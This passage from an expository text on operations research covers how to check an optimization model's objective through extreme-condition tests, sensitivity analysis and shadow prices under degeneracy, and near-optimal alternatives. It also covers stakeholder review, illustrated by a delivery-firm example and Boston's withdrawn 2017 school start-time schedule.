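McCarl gives separate instructions for each method. Combined with Chinneck's idea of forcing a variable to be positive, they suggest the following procedure for an optimum that looks wrong:

1. List the variables that are at zero, at a bound or far larger than expected. Ask someone who knows the business which of them are surprising.
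2. Force a surprising variable to take a sensible value. If this makes the model infeasible, find the constraints that conflict and check whether they are right.
3. If the model is still feasible, see how much the objective loses, and trace the loss back to particular numbers. Check these numbers and their units.
4. If the numbers are right, look for a limit that everyone takes for granted, such as how much salt a person can eat or how many parcels are waiting.
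5. If no limit is missing, ask the owner whether the plan is actually better than the one they expected. If it isn't, the objective is wrong.
6. Repair the fault and solve the model again, since the next optimum may be odd in a new way.

The objective comes late in this list because data errors are easier to confirm. A farmer can say at once that no hog yields 1,000 pounds of pork, but people may disagree about how much rural deliveries matter. The risk of this order is that analysts may fix other things and never question the objective. Dantzig found a reasonable local repair for each odd menu, so he never had to reconsider whether he should be maximizing dry weight.

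### Pushing the inputs to extremes

An analyst can also look for faults before any plan looks strange, by giving the model extreme inputs. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, calls this an extreme-condition test. The output should be plausible for any extreme and unlikely combination of inputs. For example, a factory model with no work in progress should produce nothing. Sargent also describes "degenerate tests", which remove parts of a model or use revealing inputs, such as customers who arrive faster than a clerk can serve them. These tests are unrelated to degeneracy in the technical sense.

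The parcel model passes the simplest of these tests: with zero driver-hours, it delivers nothing. With 10,000 hours, however, it delivers 10,000 town parcels and still no rural ones. A firm with that much spare time would deliver everything it had, so the model must be missing a limit on demand. Suppose 200 town parcels and 50 rural ones are waiting each day. With these limits added, a firm with 10,000 hours delivers all 250 parcels in 400 hours. But with the usual 100 hours, the optimum is still 100 town parcels and no rural ones, because the limits don't change how the objective treats rural customers.

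Extreme tests are useful partly because people know what result to expect, a point Barlas (1994) makes in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, drawing on a 1980 paper by Forrester and Senge about testing models of systems that change over time. For example, it is easy to say that a delivery firm with no drivers should deliver no parcels, but hard to say how many it should deliver on an ordinary day. Barlas describes two ways to run the test. An analyst can put extreme values into a single equation and check the result by hand, or run the whole model under extreme conditions.

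Barlas tested the idea in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, using a simulated epidemic in a growing population as the "real world". Barlas built three faulty models of it. One replaced births with a constant inflow of about 23 people a month, another wrongly assumed that people who recovered were immune for life, and a third made many small simplifications. Under normal conditions, all three closely matched the simulated epidemic and passed the standard comparisons.

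Barlas then set the recovery time so high that nobody ever recovered. In the simulated real world, the number of visibly ill people shot up and then steadily declined, because they had no children. None of the faulty models showed this decline. In the first, the number of ill people kept rising because the inflow of new people didn't depend on how many were ill. The extreme test exposed this fault in a model that had passed a sensitivity test.

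This is good evidence that a model can fit ordinary data well and still have a serious fault that extreme conditions expose. It is weaker evidence of how often analysts would find such faults, because Barlas planted them and knew how the real system would behave. In practice, as Barlas acknowledges, an analyst has to infer that behavior from theory, expert opinion and published data. The models were also meant to describe an epidemic, not to recommend a plan, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether extreme inputs reveal a wrong objective.

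### Does it matter if a model fails outside its intended range?

One possible objection to extreme tests is that no model has to work everywhere. *The role of validation in optimization models for forest management*, a review of 46 studies, notes that a model with a well-defined context may be valid even if it gives unreasonable results under extreme conditions. Sargent says that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that testing it over its whole intended range is often too expensive.

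The objection is often right. The parcel model assumes that every rural delivery takes 4 hours. This may be accurate for 10 parcels a day but badly wrong for 1,000, since one driver could then visit many farms on a single trip. An analyst who gave the model 4,000 hours and required 1,000 rural parcels would find a fault that doesn't matter to a firm with 100 hours. Fixing it would take time and make the model more complicated.

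The objection that a model is being used outside its intended range is much weaker when ordinary inputs produce an extreme solution. Dantzig gave the computer a normal calorie limit and a list of foods, and the best plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Nobody can say that this plan lies outside the model's intended range, because the model's purpose is to recommend plans. An intended range rules out such plans only if someone writes it into the constraints.

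Another reply is that conditions may change, and Barlas's experiment supports it. An extreme test may reveal early that a model fits past data for the wrong reasons, even if the extreme will never happen.

An analyst who trusts the parcel model only between 5 and 20 rural parcels a day can add both limits as constraints. The optimum will then be 80 town parcels and 5 rural ones. The number of rural parcels is at its lower limit, so the plan depends on a number that the analyst chose because the model was reliable there. The firm still has to decide separately whether 5 rural deliveries a day are enough.

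## What can sensitivity analysis reveal about an objective, and when does it mislead?

The delivery firm's model produced a plan with 100 town parcels and no rural ones. If a manager is unsure about this plan, sensitivity analysis can show how much would have to change before the model produced a different one. It can also show what the objective implies about the value of a rural parcel, but the figures that software prints are easy to misread.

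### Shadow prices, reduced costs and ranges

The shadow price of a constraint is how much relaxing it by one unit changes the best objective value. The firm has 100 driver-hours a day, and one more hour would let it deliver one more town parcel, so the shadow price of an hour is 1 parcel.

A variable that is zero in the optimal plan has a reduced cost, which is the change in the objective for each unit that someone forces into the plan. Each rural parcel that the firm requires lowers the total by 3, so its reduced cost is −3. (Some software prints this as 3.)

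Ranging shows how far one objective weight can move, with everything else fixed, before the current plan stops being optimal. The objective gives rural and town parcels a weight of 1 each. Without changing the plan, the rural weight can rise to 4 or fall without limit. The town weight can fall to 0.25 or rise without limit.

These figures help to check an objective by showing what it implies. The all-town plan is right for anyone who thinks a rural parcel is worth less than 4 town parcels. A manager who insists on 10 rural parcels gives up 4 town parcels for each one, a net loss of 3, and so presumably thinks a rural parcel is worth at least 4 town parcels. If the manager also says that rural parcels matter about twice as much as town ones, either the requirement or the statement is wrong, unless the requirement has another purpose, such as meeting a legal duty.

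A range can also reveal the missing limit on demand that the test with 10,000 hours exposed. In the original model, an extra hour is worth 1 parcel no matter how many hours the firm has. If only 200 town parcels and 50 rural ones are waiting, an extra hour is worth 1 parcel up to 200 hours, 0.25 of a parcel from 200 to 400 hours, and nothing after that.

Managers can lose money by forgetting that a shadow price holds only within a range. Rubin and Wagner (1990), in *Shadow Prices*, warn that misreading shadow prices can lead to expensive mistakes, especially unwarranted capital investments. For example, a manager who saw a shadow price of 1 parcel per hour and tripled the firm's hours to 300 would expect 300 parcels a day, but with the same parcels waiting, the firm would deliver only 225.

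Even a correct range doesn't show what happens beyond it. *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* (Dimény and Koltai, 2020) gives three small models in which one input is 14.5 and its shadow price holds up to 15. If the input is only an estimate, its true value could easily be above 15. Above 15, the price hardly changes in one model (from 1.04 to 1.00) and falls to 0.43 in another, while the third model has no feasible plan. Dimény and Koltai recommend calculating the best objective value for every possible value of an important input, so that managers can see what happens outside the range.

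### Why changing a weight leads to jumps

A manager who wants only a few more rural deliveries can't get them by raising the rural weight, because the plan jumps from 100 town parcels to 25 rural ones when the weight passes 4.

This is because any mixed plan that uses all the hours is a blend of these two extremes. Its score is the same blend of their scores, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. For example, a plan with 60 town parcels and 10 rural ones scores 99 at a weight of 3.9, while the all-town plan scores 100. At a weight of 4.1, the mixed plan scores 101 and the all-rural plan scores 102.5.

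More constraints create more corners, so the plan may change in several smaller jumps. Added constraints can also produce a mix of town and rural parcels, but the weight does not control the proportions. If the depot can handle only 15 rural parcels a day, any weight above 4 gives 40 town parcels and 15 rural ones.

The manager can get gradual changes by making each extra rural parcel count for less than the one before. Suppose the objective is t + 8r − 0.2r², where t is the number of town parcels and r the number of rural ones. The first rural parcel now counts for nearly 8 town parcels, and the tenth for about 4. Using all the hours means t = 100 − 4r, so the score is 100 + 4r − 0.2r². This is highest at r = 10, which gives 60 town parcels and 10 rural ones. Raising the 8 to 8.4 moves the optimum only slightly, to 56 town parcels and 11 rural ones.

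Jumps make it hard to judge a weight from the plan. Every rural weight below 4 gives the same 100 town parcels, so a manager's approval of that plan does not show that 1 is the right weight. The difference between 1 and 3 could matter a lot later, for instance if better roads cut the time for a rural delivery to 2 hours. Developers who adjust the weights in an agent's reward function may have the same problem.

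### When one shadow price should be two

Now suppose only 100 town parcels are waiting each day, which adds the constraint t ≤ 100. The best plan is still 100 town parcels, but the corner is degenerate because three constraints bind there: the hours, the town limit and the rule that rural parcels can't be negative.

This doesn't harm the plan, but it makes the shadow price of an hour ambiguous. With one hour less, the firm delivers 99 parcels and loses 1. With one hour more, it has no town parcels left, so it can only put the hour towards a rural parcel and gain 0.25. Losing an hour therefore matters four times as much as gaining one, yet solvers usually report a single shadow price.

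Which price appears depends on how the solver happens to describe the corner. The simplex method identifies a corner by just enough constraints to fix it, and here two different pairs can serve:

| Constraints used to fix the corner | Price of an hour | Allowable increase in hours | Allowable decrease in hours | Reduced cost of a rural parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and no negative rural parcels | 1 | 0 | 100 | −3 |
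| Hours and town limit | 0.25 | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are mathematically correct, but a manager could easily misuse either. Suppose each parcel earns $10 and overtime costs $6 an hour. The row that values an extra hour at 1 parcel makes an hour of overtime look like a gain of $4. In fact the extra hour brings in $2.50, so the firm loses $3.50. The other row may be worse for someone checking the objective. It gives rural parcels a reduced cost of 0, which suggests that the firm could add one without lowering the total, but requiring one lowers the total by 3.

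Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, sets out a general rule for finding both prices. Let y be the price of an hour and z the price of raising the town limit by one. The prices must satisfy three conditions:

- A town parcel uses one hour and one unit of the town limit, so y + z must be at least 1.
- A rural parcel uses four hours, so 4y must be at least 1.
- Together, the 100 hours and the 100 units of the town limit must be worth exactly the 100 parcels in the best plan, so y + z = 1.

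Since neither price can be negative, y can be anything from 0.25 to 1. The smallest value is what the firm gains from having one more hour, and the largest is what it loses from having one hour less.

Researchers have warned for decades that sensitivity analysis output from standard solvers can mislead. Dimény and Koltai credit Evans and Baker (1982) with examples showing that managers can misinterpret the output of most commercial solvers when a solution is degenerate, with serious consequences for their decisions. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Jansen, de Jong and colleagues, 1997) describes the problems that standard software can cause and proposes a framework for a complete analysis. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (Koltai and Terlaky, 2000) concludes that the usual output doesn't satisfactorily answer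 managers' questions when the solution is degenerate.

Sensitivity analysis can mislead partly because software usually reports the range over which the solver's chosen description of the corner stays optimal. A manager is more likely to ask how far the hours can change while the firm still delivers only town parcels, or over what range an extra hour keeps the same value. Ghaffari Hadigheh and Terlaky (2004) treat these as three separate types of analysis in *Sensitivity analysis in linear optimization*. The three ranges are the same when the solution isn't degenerate, which may be why people tend not to notice the difference.

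This problem occurs in real software. In 1987, Ho showed that the solver LINDO gave one requirement a shadow price of zero, although raising that requirement by 0.1 increased the minimum cost by 1.8. Dimény and Koltai found a similar fault with CPLEX, a widely used commercial solver, on a six-month plan for hiring and production. The shadow price it reported for the first month's demand was valid only if demand fell. Both examples come from textbooks, so they show that the mistake is easy to make but not how often it has cost a firm money. Still, degeneracy is common in large models, and few users are likely to look for it.

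The warning sign is an allowable increase or decrease of zero. An analyst who sees one can solve the model twice more, once with an extra hour and once with an hour less. For the parcel model, this takes moments and gives both shadow prices directly.

### Changing several inputs at once

Ranging changes one input at a time, so it can miss combinations that matter. In the original parcel model, which has no limit on town parcels, the manager might be unsure whether the right rural weight is 1 or 3, and whether a rural delivery takes 4 hours or 2. Starting from a weight of 1 and a time of 4 hours, changing either input alone leaves the plan at 100 town parcels, but changing both switches it to 50 rural parcels and no town parcels.

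*The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* addresses part of this problem by finding the largest percentage by which all the objective weights can be wrong at once without changing the optimum. In the parcel model this is 60%, because the plan changes when the town weight falls to 0.4 and the rural weight rises to 1.6. The separate ranges look more reassuring, since they allow the rural weight to rise by 300% or the town weight to fall by 75%.

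Global sensitivity analysis goes further and varies all the doubtful inputs together across their plausible values. A common measure is the first-order sensitivity index:

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here y is the output, xᵢ is one input, E is an average and V is a variance. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew that input's true value.

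Suppose all four combinations of weight and delivery time are equally likely, and the output is the number of rural parcels. The output is 0 in three cases and 50 in the other, so its variance is about 469. The average output is 0 when the weight is 1 and 25 when it is 3. The variance of these two averages is about 156, so the index for the weight is one third. The index for the delivery time is also one third. The remaining third comes from the combination of the two, and changing one input at a time would not reveal it.

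Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, argue that changing one input at a time is adequate only when the output responds linearly to the inputs. This criticism applies to linear programs too. The parcel model's objective is a weighted sum, but its optimal plan stays the same under most input changes and jumps under others.

Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. With three inputs, these combinations can be pictured as a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre reaches only points inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and that sphere fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent share is 0.25%, and the analyst examines only a few lines within it.

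Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 subject areas. They found that 34% changed one input at a time and 41% used global methods, while the rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. They concluded that 42% of the papers failed to explore their inputs properly. Their estimate of the share with inadequate methods ranges from just over 20% to 65%, partly because it was often unclear whether a model was linear. The review covered many kinds of models besides optimization models, so these figures are only a rough guide to practice in operations research.

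Global analysis also helps to find plain mistakes, because unusual combinations of inputs often make a faulty model crash or behave strangely. Saltelli and colleagues say that analysts rarely run this kind of analysis without finding errors. They also suggest that people avoid it partly because the honest range of results may be too wide to support any recommendation.

Even a thorough search over the inputs can mislead if the firm has to act before it knows what they are. *Decision making under uncertainty* (2000) questions the common claim that a plan is fairly safe if it stays optimal over a wide range of inputs. To see how this claim can fail, suppose the firm has three ways to prepare for a day that is equally likely to be busy or quiet:

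- Hire an extra driver now for $100.
- Pay a driver $20 to be on call, plus $90 if the day is busy.
- Do nothing, and lose $200 if the day is busy.

The firm would hire the driver now if it knew the day would be busy, and do nothing if it knew the day would be quiet. An analyst who solved the model separately for each kind of day would therefore never see the on-call driver in an optimal plan. But the on-call driver costs $65 on average, while the other two choices each cost $100.

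### Searching for good plans that look different

A sensitivity analysis of the inputs produces only plans that are optimal for some set of inputs. An analyst can instead keep the inputs fixed and look for plans that score almost as well as the optimum but are very different from it. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) describe a way to do this in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. They argue that planners often can't put every important issue into a model, so a plan that scores slightly worse may be much better in reality.

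Their method has the name Hop, Skip, Jump. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, explain the steps:

1. Solve the model and record the best score.
2. Decide how much of that score to give up, and add a constraint that no plan may lose more than this.
3. Replace the objective with a new one, which is to minimize the total of all the variables that were above zero in the first plan.
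4. Solve again. Then add any newly used variables to the total and repeat, until no new plans appear or there are enough to compare.

Suppose the firm's town has a north side and a south side. A parcel takes 1 hour on either side, and a rural parcel still takes 4. The solver first returns 100 parcels for the north side. If the manager will accept a loss of 15 parcels, every later plan must deliver at least 85. Minimizing north-side parcels gives a plan with 100 parcels for the south side and none for the north. Minimizing all town parcels then gives 80 in town and 5 rural ones. These plans have used all three variables, so the search has no new ones to bring in.

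The north and south plans score the same, so the objective gives no weight to how the firm divides its service between the two sides. If the manager cares about that, the objective is incomplete. The rural plan shows that making 5 rural deliveries would mean giving up 15 parcels in total, which the manager may or may not think worthwhile.

The method can return needlessly poor plans. When it minimizes north-side parcels, a plan with 85 south-side parcels and 15 idle hours does as well as one with 100 south-side parcels. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), which plans the energy supply of a university campus, changes the method to exclude plans that could score better on the original objective without becoming less different.

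What the analysis reveals also depends heavily on the tolerated loss. Each rural parcel in a plan lowers the total by 3 parcels, so a manager who tolerated a loss of only 2 would never see a plan with a whole rural parcel in it. Small tolerances are therefore good for revealing omissions that can be fixed with little loss, but they can hide the most serious ones. Brill similarly points out in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that if a model omits something important, the best real plan may be one that the model ranks as inferior even with several objectives.

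Energy planners now use such methods widely. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) studied ways to import fuels and chemicals made with electricity. For each import route, it mapped the designs that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest one, and found a large set of structurally different designs. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a study of power grids, notes that the costs of such plans may differ by much less than the uncertainty in those costs. In that case, there is little reason to insist on the calculated optimum.

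*G-ORACLE* (2026) also cites research showing that a national electricity system developed substantially differently from the cost-optimal path. This suggests that planners who present a single optimum leave out plans that people might well choose. It doesn't prove that cost was the wrong objective, since governments and companies may have made poor choices.

A few alternatives may still give a false impression of what is possible. *ORACLE* (2025) tested existing search methods on a large model of Switzerland's energy system and found that they missed significant parts of the near-optimal range. If none of the alternatives serves a certain region, the cause may be the search method rather than the cost of serving that region.

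### Terms that nobody wrote down

Sensitivity analysis can vary only what the model contains. The manager could test the rural weight because the model counted rural parcels separately. If the analyst had used one variable for all parcels, with an average delivery time, the manager would have had no rural weight to change and no sign that rural customers were losing out.

Near-optimal alternatives can partly overcome this limit. The parcel objective had no term for fairness between north and south, but the model had a variable for each side, so the search could find plans that treated the two sides differently. Energy researchers have done this with real systems. *G-ORACLE* describes a study that used near-optimal designs to show a trade-off between low cost and fairness between regions.

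As with the content recommender, this works only if the model describes what the objective leaves out. Suppose drivers can save time by throwing parcels over garden gates, and the firm's delivery times come from drivers who do this. If the model has no variable for broken parcels, the analyst could vary every weight, calculate both shadow prices and generate a hundred alternatives without learning about the breakage. Saltelli and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis in general leaves out uncertainty about any assumption outside the chosen inputs. The analyst can add a variable for damage and a penalty for it, but only after learning about the damage from outside the model, such as from a customer's complaint.

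## What happens when the people affected review an optimal plan?

A complaint about a broken parcel can alert an analyst to something missing from the model. Face validation is a way to find such omissions before anyone carries out the plan.

### Whom to ask and what to show them

*The role of validation in optimization models for forest management* describes the usual kind of review, in which experts look at a model's recommendation, often as a map or chart, and use their professional judgment to decide whether it is plausible. The people who would have to live with the plan are also worth asking, but they may judge whether it is acceptable rather than whether it is plausible. A driver can say whether 100 town parcels can be delivered in 100 hours. A rural customer can't judge that, but can say that a plan with no rural parcels is unacceptable. The driver would be objecting to the model's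 facts and the customer to its goal, so the analyst needs to record why people reject a plan as well as how many do.

Reviewers can only object to what they see, so the delivery firm's manager needs to see the parcels listed by area, not just the total. Reviewers should also see a few near-optimal alternatives, since it is hard to judge a plan without knowing what else was possible.

Face validation has no standard pass mark. The delivery firm could decide beforehand that a plan fails if any address would wait more than a week for a parcel, or if a reviewer points out a harm that the manager would give up ten deliveries to avoid. Without such a rule, it is easy to explain away an objection.

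### Two ideas of a valid model

Researchers have long disagreed about what makes a model valid. Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen, in *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, describe one tradition in which a valid model is an accurate picture of reality. Naylor and Finger wrote in 1967 that validating a model means proving it true, and their final test was whether its predictions matched the data. In the other tradition, a model is valid if it is good enough for its purpose. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, argued in 1961 that validity has no useful meaning apart from a purpose.

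According to Pala and colleagues, *Model validation in operations research* (Landry, Malouin and Oral, 1983) found that early operations researchers cared whether a model was useful, usable and worth its cost, as well as accurate. Later, "valid" came to mean only "accurate". By the 1970s analysts were working on social and economic problems, and they built many models that few people used.

Landry and colleagues proposed checking each stage of the work separately. Two of their checks directly concern the objective. Conceptual validation tests whether the analyst is looking at the problem from the right perspective, and operational validation tests whether the recommendations are useful to the people they are meant for. A model could pass the other checks, which cover the data, the translation into mathematics and the method of solution, and still maximize the wrong thing.

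Gass (1983), in *Decision-Aiding Models*, stresses the analyst's duty to give users the information they need to decide whether and how to use a model. According to Pala and colleagues, he also argued that confidence belongs to a particular user and not to the model, so a school district and its parents could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same model. Pala and colleagues point out that developers who judge their own model would be testing it against the same beliefs they used to build it.

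The first idea of validity is hard to apply to optimization models. A firm can compare a forecast of next month's parcels with the actual number, but an optimization model recommends what the firm should do, and nobody can observe the correct recommendation. The firm can't use its past plans as the standard, because it built the model hoping to improve on them. A small trial is sometimes possible, for example with a new way of managing stock, but in forestry a trial could take decades.

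### Boston's school start times

Boston's attempt to change its school start times in 2017 shows what can happen when thousands of people review an optimized plan. The city's public schools spent over a tenth of their $1 billion budget on transport. A bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses the district needs.

In *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the model they developed at MIT for the district. They began with bus routes. Their algorithm found a way to serve the existing schedule with 530 buses instead of 650. To keep the transition smooth, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

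Choosing the start times was harder. Most had hardly changed since 1990, and 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although doctors recommend that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. In 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30. Respondents tended to prefer times between 8:00 and 8:30, but disagreed widely, even within a single school. The researchers calculated that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses.

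The district therefore turned to broader goals, on which people agreed more. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted the results to be equitable. The model combined such goals into one objective:

minimize η₁c₁ + η₂c₂ + η₃c₃ + …

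Each c measures how badly a schedule does on one goal, and each η is the weight the district gives that goal. Some of these measures depend on one school's start time, while others depend on the start times of two schools, which lets the model estimate whether the same bus could serve both. The computer improved the schedule a few schools at a time. The result was not proven to be optimal, but tests on invented districts suggested that this method came close.

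The chosen schedule looked very good on these goals. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 fell from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 fell from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that the schedule would free as much as $18 million for classrooms. On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for the change.

Parents saw the list of new times the following night. WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools, most of them for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. Some would start at 7:15 and, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*, finish as early as 1:15. *5 questions about Boston's plan to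 change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that within two weeks a petition had nearly 9,000 signatures and about 200 opponents had attended a school committee meeting.

On 22 December Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that they would have caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Chang kept the policy's aims and promised a new schedule for later years. The district also kept the bus-routing algorithm, using it for two years in a row according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

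The two halves of the project fit the two ideas of validity fairly well. The district could test the routing algorithm by running fewer buses and timing the rides, and the algorithm passed. The district had no such test for the start-time objective, so the first real check came when families read the list.

### A wrong objective, a missing limit or a conflict?

The withdrawal alone doesn't show why people rejected the plan. Its objective may have left something out or lacked a sensible limit, or perhaps any plan would have hurt somebody.

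The clearest omission was disruption, since none of the four main goals counted how far a school's start time moved. The researchers knew how to include this, and they list a penalty for changing start times among the possibilities they explored with the district. In his letter, Chang gave disruption as the reason for withdrawing the schedule. Many of the angry parents told WBUR that they supported later high school starts but didn't see why their own schools had to move so far, which suggests that they objected to the plan and not to its main aim.

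The objective also counted the district's costs but not the families'. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reports that parents complained they would have to pay for after-school care if school ended earlier. One father expected this to cost families thousands of dollars. If 9,000 families each paid $2,000 more, the total would be $18 million, as much as the plan was supposed to free for classrooms.

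The Henderson School's new start time looks like a broken promise. The school teaches children with special medical and behavioural needs alongside other children, from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, but the plan moved Henderson's start from 8:30 to 7:15. One family there already needed almost two hours to get a three-year-old with a feeding tube out of the house. Anyone who knew the school could have questioned the change by reading the list of new start times. Bertsimas and colleagues say they gave extra weight to the preferences of schools with many special education students. But in a weighted sum, a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any one school's needs, so if the district meant its promise to be firm, it needed a constraint.

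A small example shows how a missing limit and a real conflict can occur together. Suppose one bus serves three schools, which must start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The high school now has the 7:30 slot, elementary school A has 8:30 and elementary school B has 9:30. The district wants the high school to start after 8:00, and it wants no elementary school to start at 9:30, because its pupils would finish after 4:00. The high school must therefore take the 9:30 slot, which leaves two plans:

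| | High school | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 |
| Plan 1 | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 |
| Plan 2 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 |

Both plans meet the two goals with one bus, so the objective rates them equally. But Plan 1 moves school B two hours earlier, while Plan 2 moves each elementary school one hour earlier. A rule that no school may open more than an hour earlier than before would select Plan 2 without adding a bus. Parents who want both elementary schools kept out of the 7:30 slot can't get that from a new rule alone. The district would have to buy another bus or give up one of its goals.

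A district can tell the two problems apart by adding the limit that people ask for and solving again. If the new plan costs little more, the objection has revealed an omission that is easy to fix. If it needs a hundred more buses, the district has to choose between groups of people. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, reports in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extremes such as a 1:30 finish. They would still have faced a conflict, because many high school families welcomed the plan, as did a Henderson parent who looked forward to having her children home earlier.

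Equity was also in dispute. In GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), Chang told a mostly white audience that 10% of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black students and 27% of Latino students. Under the new plan, the figure would be just under half for every group. This closes the gap by giving more children in every group an early start. One equity measure in the researchers' appendix works the same way. It squares the difference between two groups' average costs, so it is zero whenever the groups do equally badly. It also doesn't measure whether a 7:15 start is harder for a parent with fixed shifts than for one who works from home. According to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was among the groups that said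 the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour.

The people who objected most loudly may not have been typical of the families affected. Ito had criticized the plan publicly in 2017, but he reconsidered after the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although about 15% of families in the school system are white. One photograph is weak evidence, and the NAACP's objection suggests that opposition was broader. But the district's earlier survey had a similar bias, because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. If a district decided by counting objections, it could protect the families who already had the best times.

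Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of the whims of special interests. That seems to overstate how much the community had agreed on. People had agreed on broad goals, but few had seen what those goals meant for their own school, and many no longer agreed once they had.

### Showing people the plan earlier

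Before the vote, the district held community meetings and ran a survey that drew more than 10,000 responses. But it mostly asked people what they wanted, and they didn't see the resulting times until the decision seemed final. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) says the Boston plan failed because people felt excluded from the process.

Boston's families at least saw the schedule before it took effect. In Louisville, the school district hired a company to reduce the number of bus routes, and cut them from 730 to 600, or about 18%. That is close to the reduction Boston's algorithm had found possible, though Boston chose to make only part of it. The result in Louisville was reportedly a "transportation disaster". *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, blames the decision to minimize routes, not the optimization method.

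Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian of Yale on a different approach in San Francisco. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, they used a simpler estimate of transport costs so that the computer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. Officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints, then look at the best schedules that remained. This let them discover what they objected to while the schedule was still easy to change. The district adopted new times in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey of elementary school parents and staff a year later suggested that most approved.

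This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the earlier review was the reason. A new state law required later starts, so schools could not have kept the old times for long. Schools were also teaching online because of the pandemic, which made it easier to change the schedule. People who have lived with a schedule for a year may also approve of it partly because they have rearranged their lives around it.

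### How often do outsiders check?

Published models rarely get as much scrutiny as Boston's. *The role of validation in optimization models for forest management* examined 46 studies of models for practical problems such as when to harvest trees. Seven had no operational validation. The other 39 had some form of face validation, often combined with another method, such as comparison with other models. But in many cases the face validation was just the authors saying that they had applied the model and it performed well.

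The review calls this inadequate because people tend to be biased in favour of their own models. It found only a few cases in which users or outside experts helped develop or evaluate a model. In one, the researchers obtained funding specifically for validation, and experienced staff at a forest company checked the model and put its results into practice. The review recommends that every study include face validation, preferably by outsiders, along with at least one other technique and an explicit discussion of whether the model serves its purpose. That discussion was often missing, as authors generally showed that their models worked without relating this to what the models were for.

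These figures show how often researchers report a check, not how many faults the checks catch. A paper might not mention an absurd harvest plan that a forester spotted and the researchers fixed before publication, and nobody would know to count one that the forester missed. Measuring the catch rate directly would require showing reviewers plans from both sound models and models with known mistakes, then counting the mistakes they caught and the good plans they wrongly rejected. Barlas planted faults in this way in the epidemic experiment, but to evaluate tests rather than human reviewers.

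### What an unvalidated model is still good for

Many models will never get a proper test, and some are useful anyway. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, uses "bad" for models that conflict with the data or that nobody has been able to check. Hodges worked at RAND, where the main examples were simulations of combat. The paper lists six legitimate uses:

- Summarizing large amounts of data, or giving people a reason to collect better data.
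- Running part of an automatic system, as long as someone measures the system's results without relying on the model.
- Arguing from a case that is known to be too favourable or too harsh.
- Prompting ideas that people then check in some other way.
- Illustrating an idea in order to sell it, as an architect's scale model does.
- Training people, even with deliberate inaccuracies. Some railway simulators show a striped pattern in the side windows because simulated telegraph poles distracted the trainees.

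The third use would work for the delivery firm. Delivering the 70 town parcels and 10 rural ones it has promised takes 110 hours in a model that ignores traffic jams. Jams can only add to that time, so the firm can conclude that 100 hours are not enough.

Checking an objective by examining its optimum is closest to the fourth use. In Hodges's words, a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". Anne Dantzig used the computer's menus for suggestions. Similarly, a manager who sees a strange plan can be prompted to ask whether rural customers matter, but the manager has to answer that question.

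Hodges is much more sceptical about plausible results. He imagines researchers who prepare briefing charts with blanks where the model's numbers should go, and hire his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. They throw away any set of charts they can't explain and keep the rest. Hodges argues that these researchers are in the same logical position as researchers who use a combat model, because modellers usually check such models by asking whether the output is reasonable, and change the model if it isn't.

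Like the farm modellers Howitt describes, a district could keep adding exceptions for schools that complained until no one objected, even if the weights were still wrong. If the district kept the rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them, a later reviewer could see whether each change corrected the objective or only removed the complaint. The district could also show the final plan to people who had no part in the earlier rounds, or use the same weights to plan a different year and see whether the new schedule makes sense without the exceptions.

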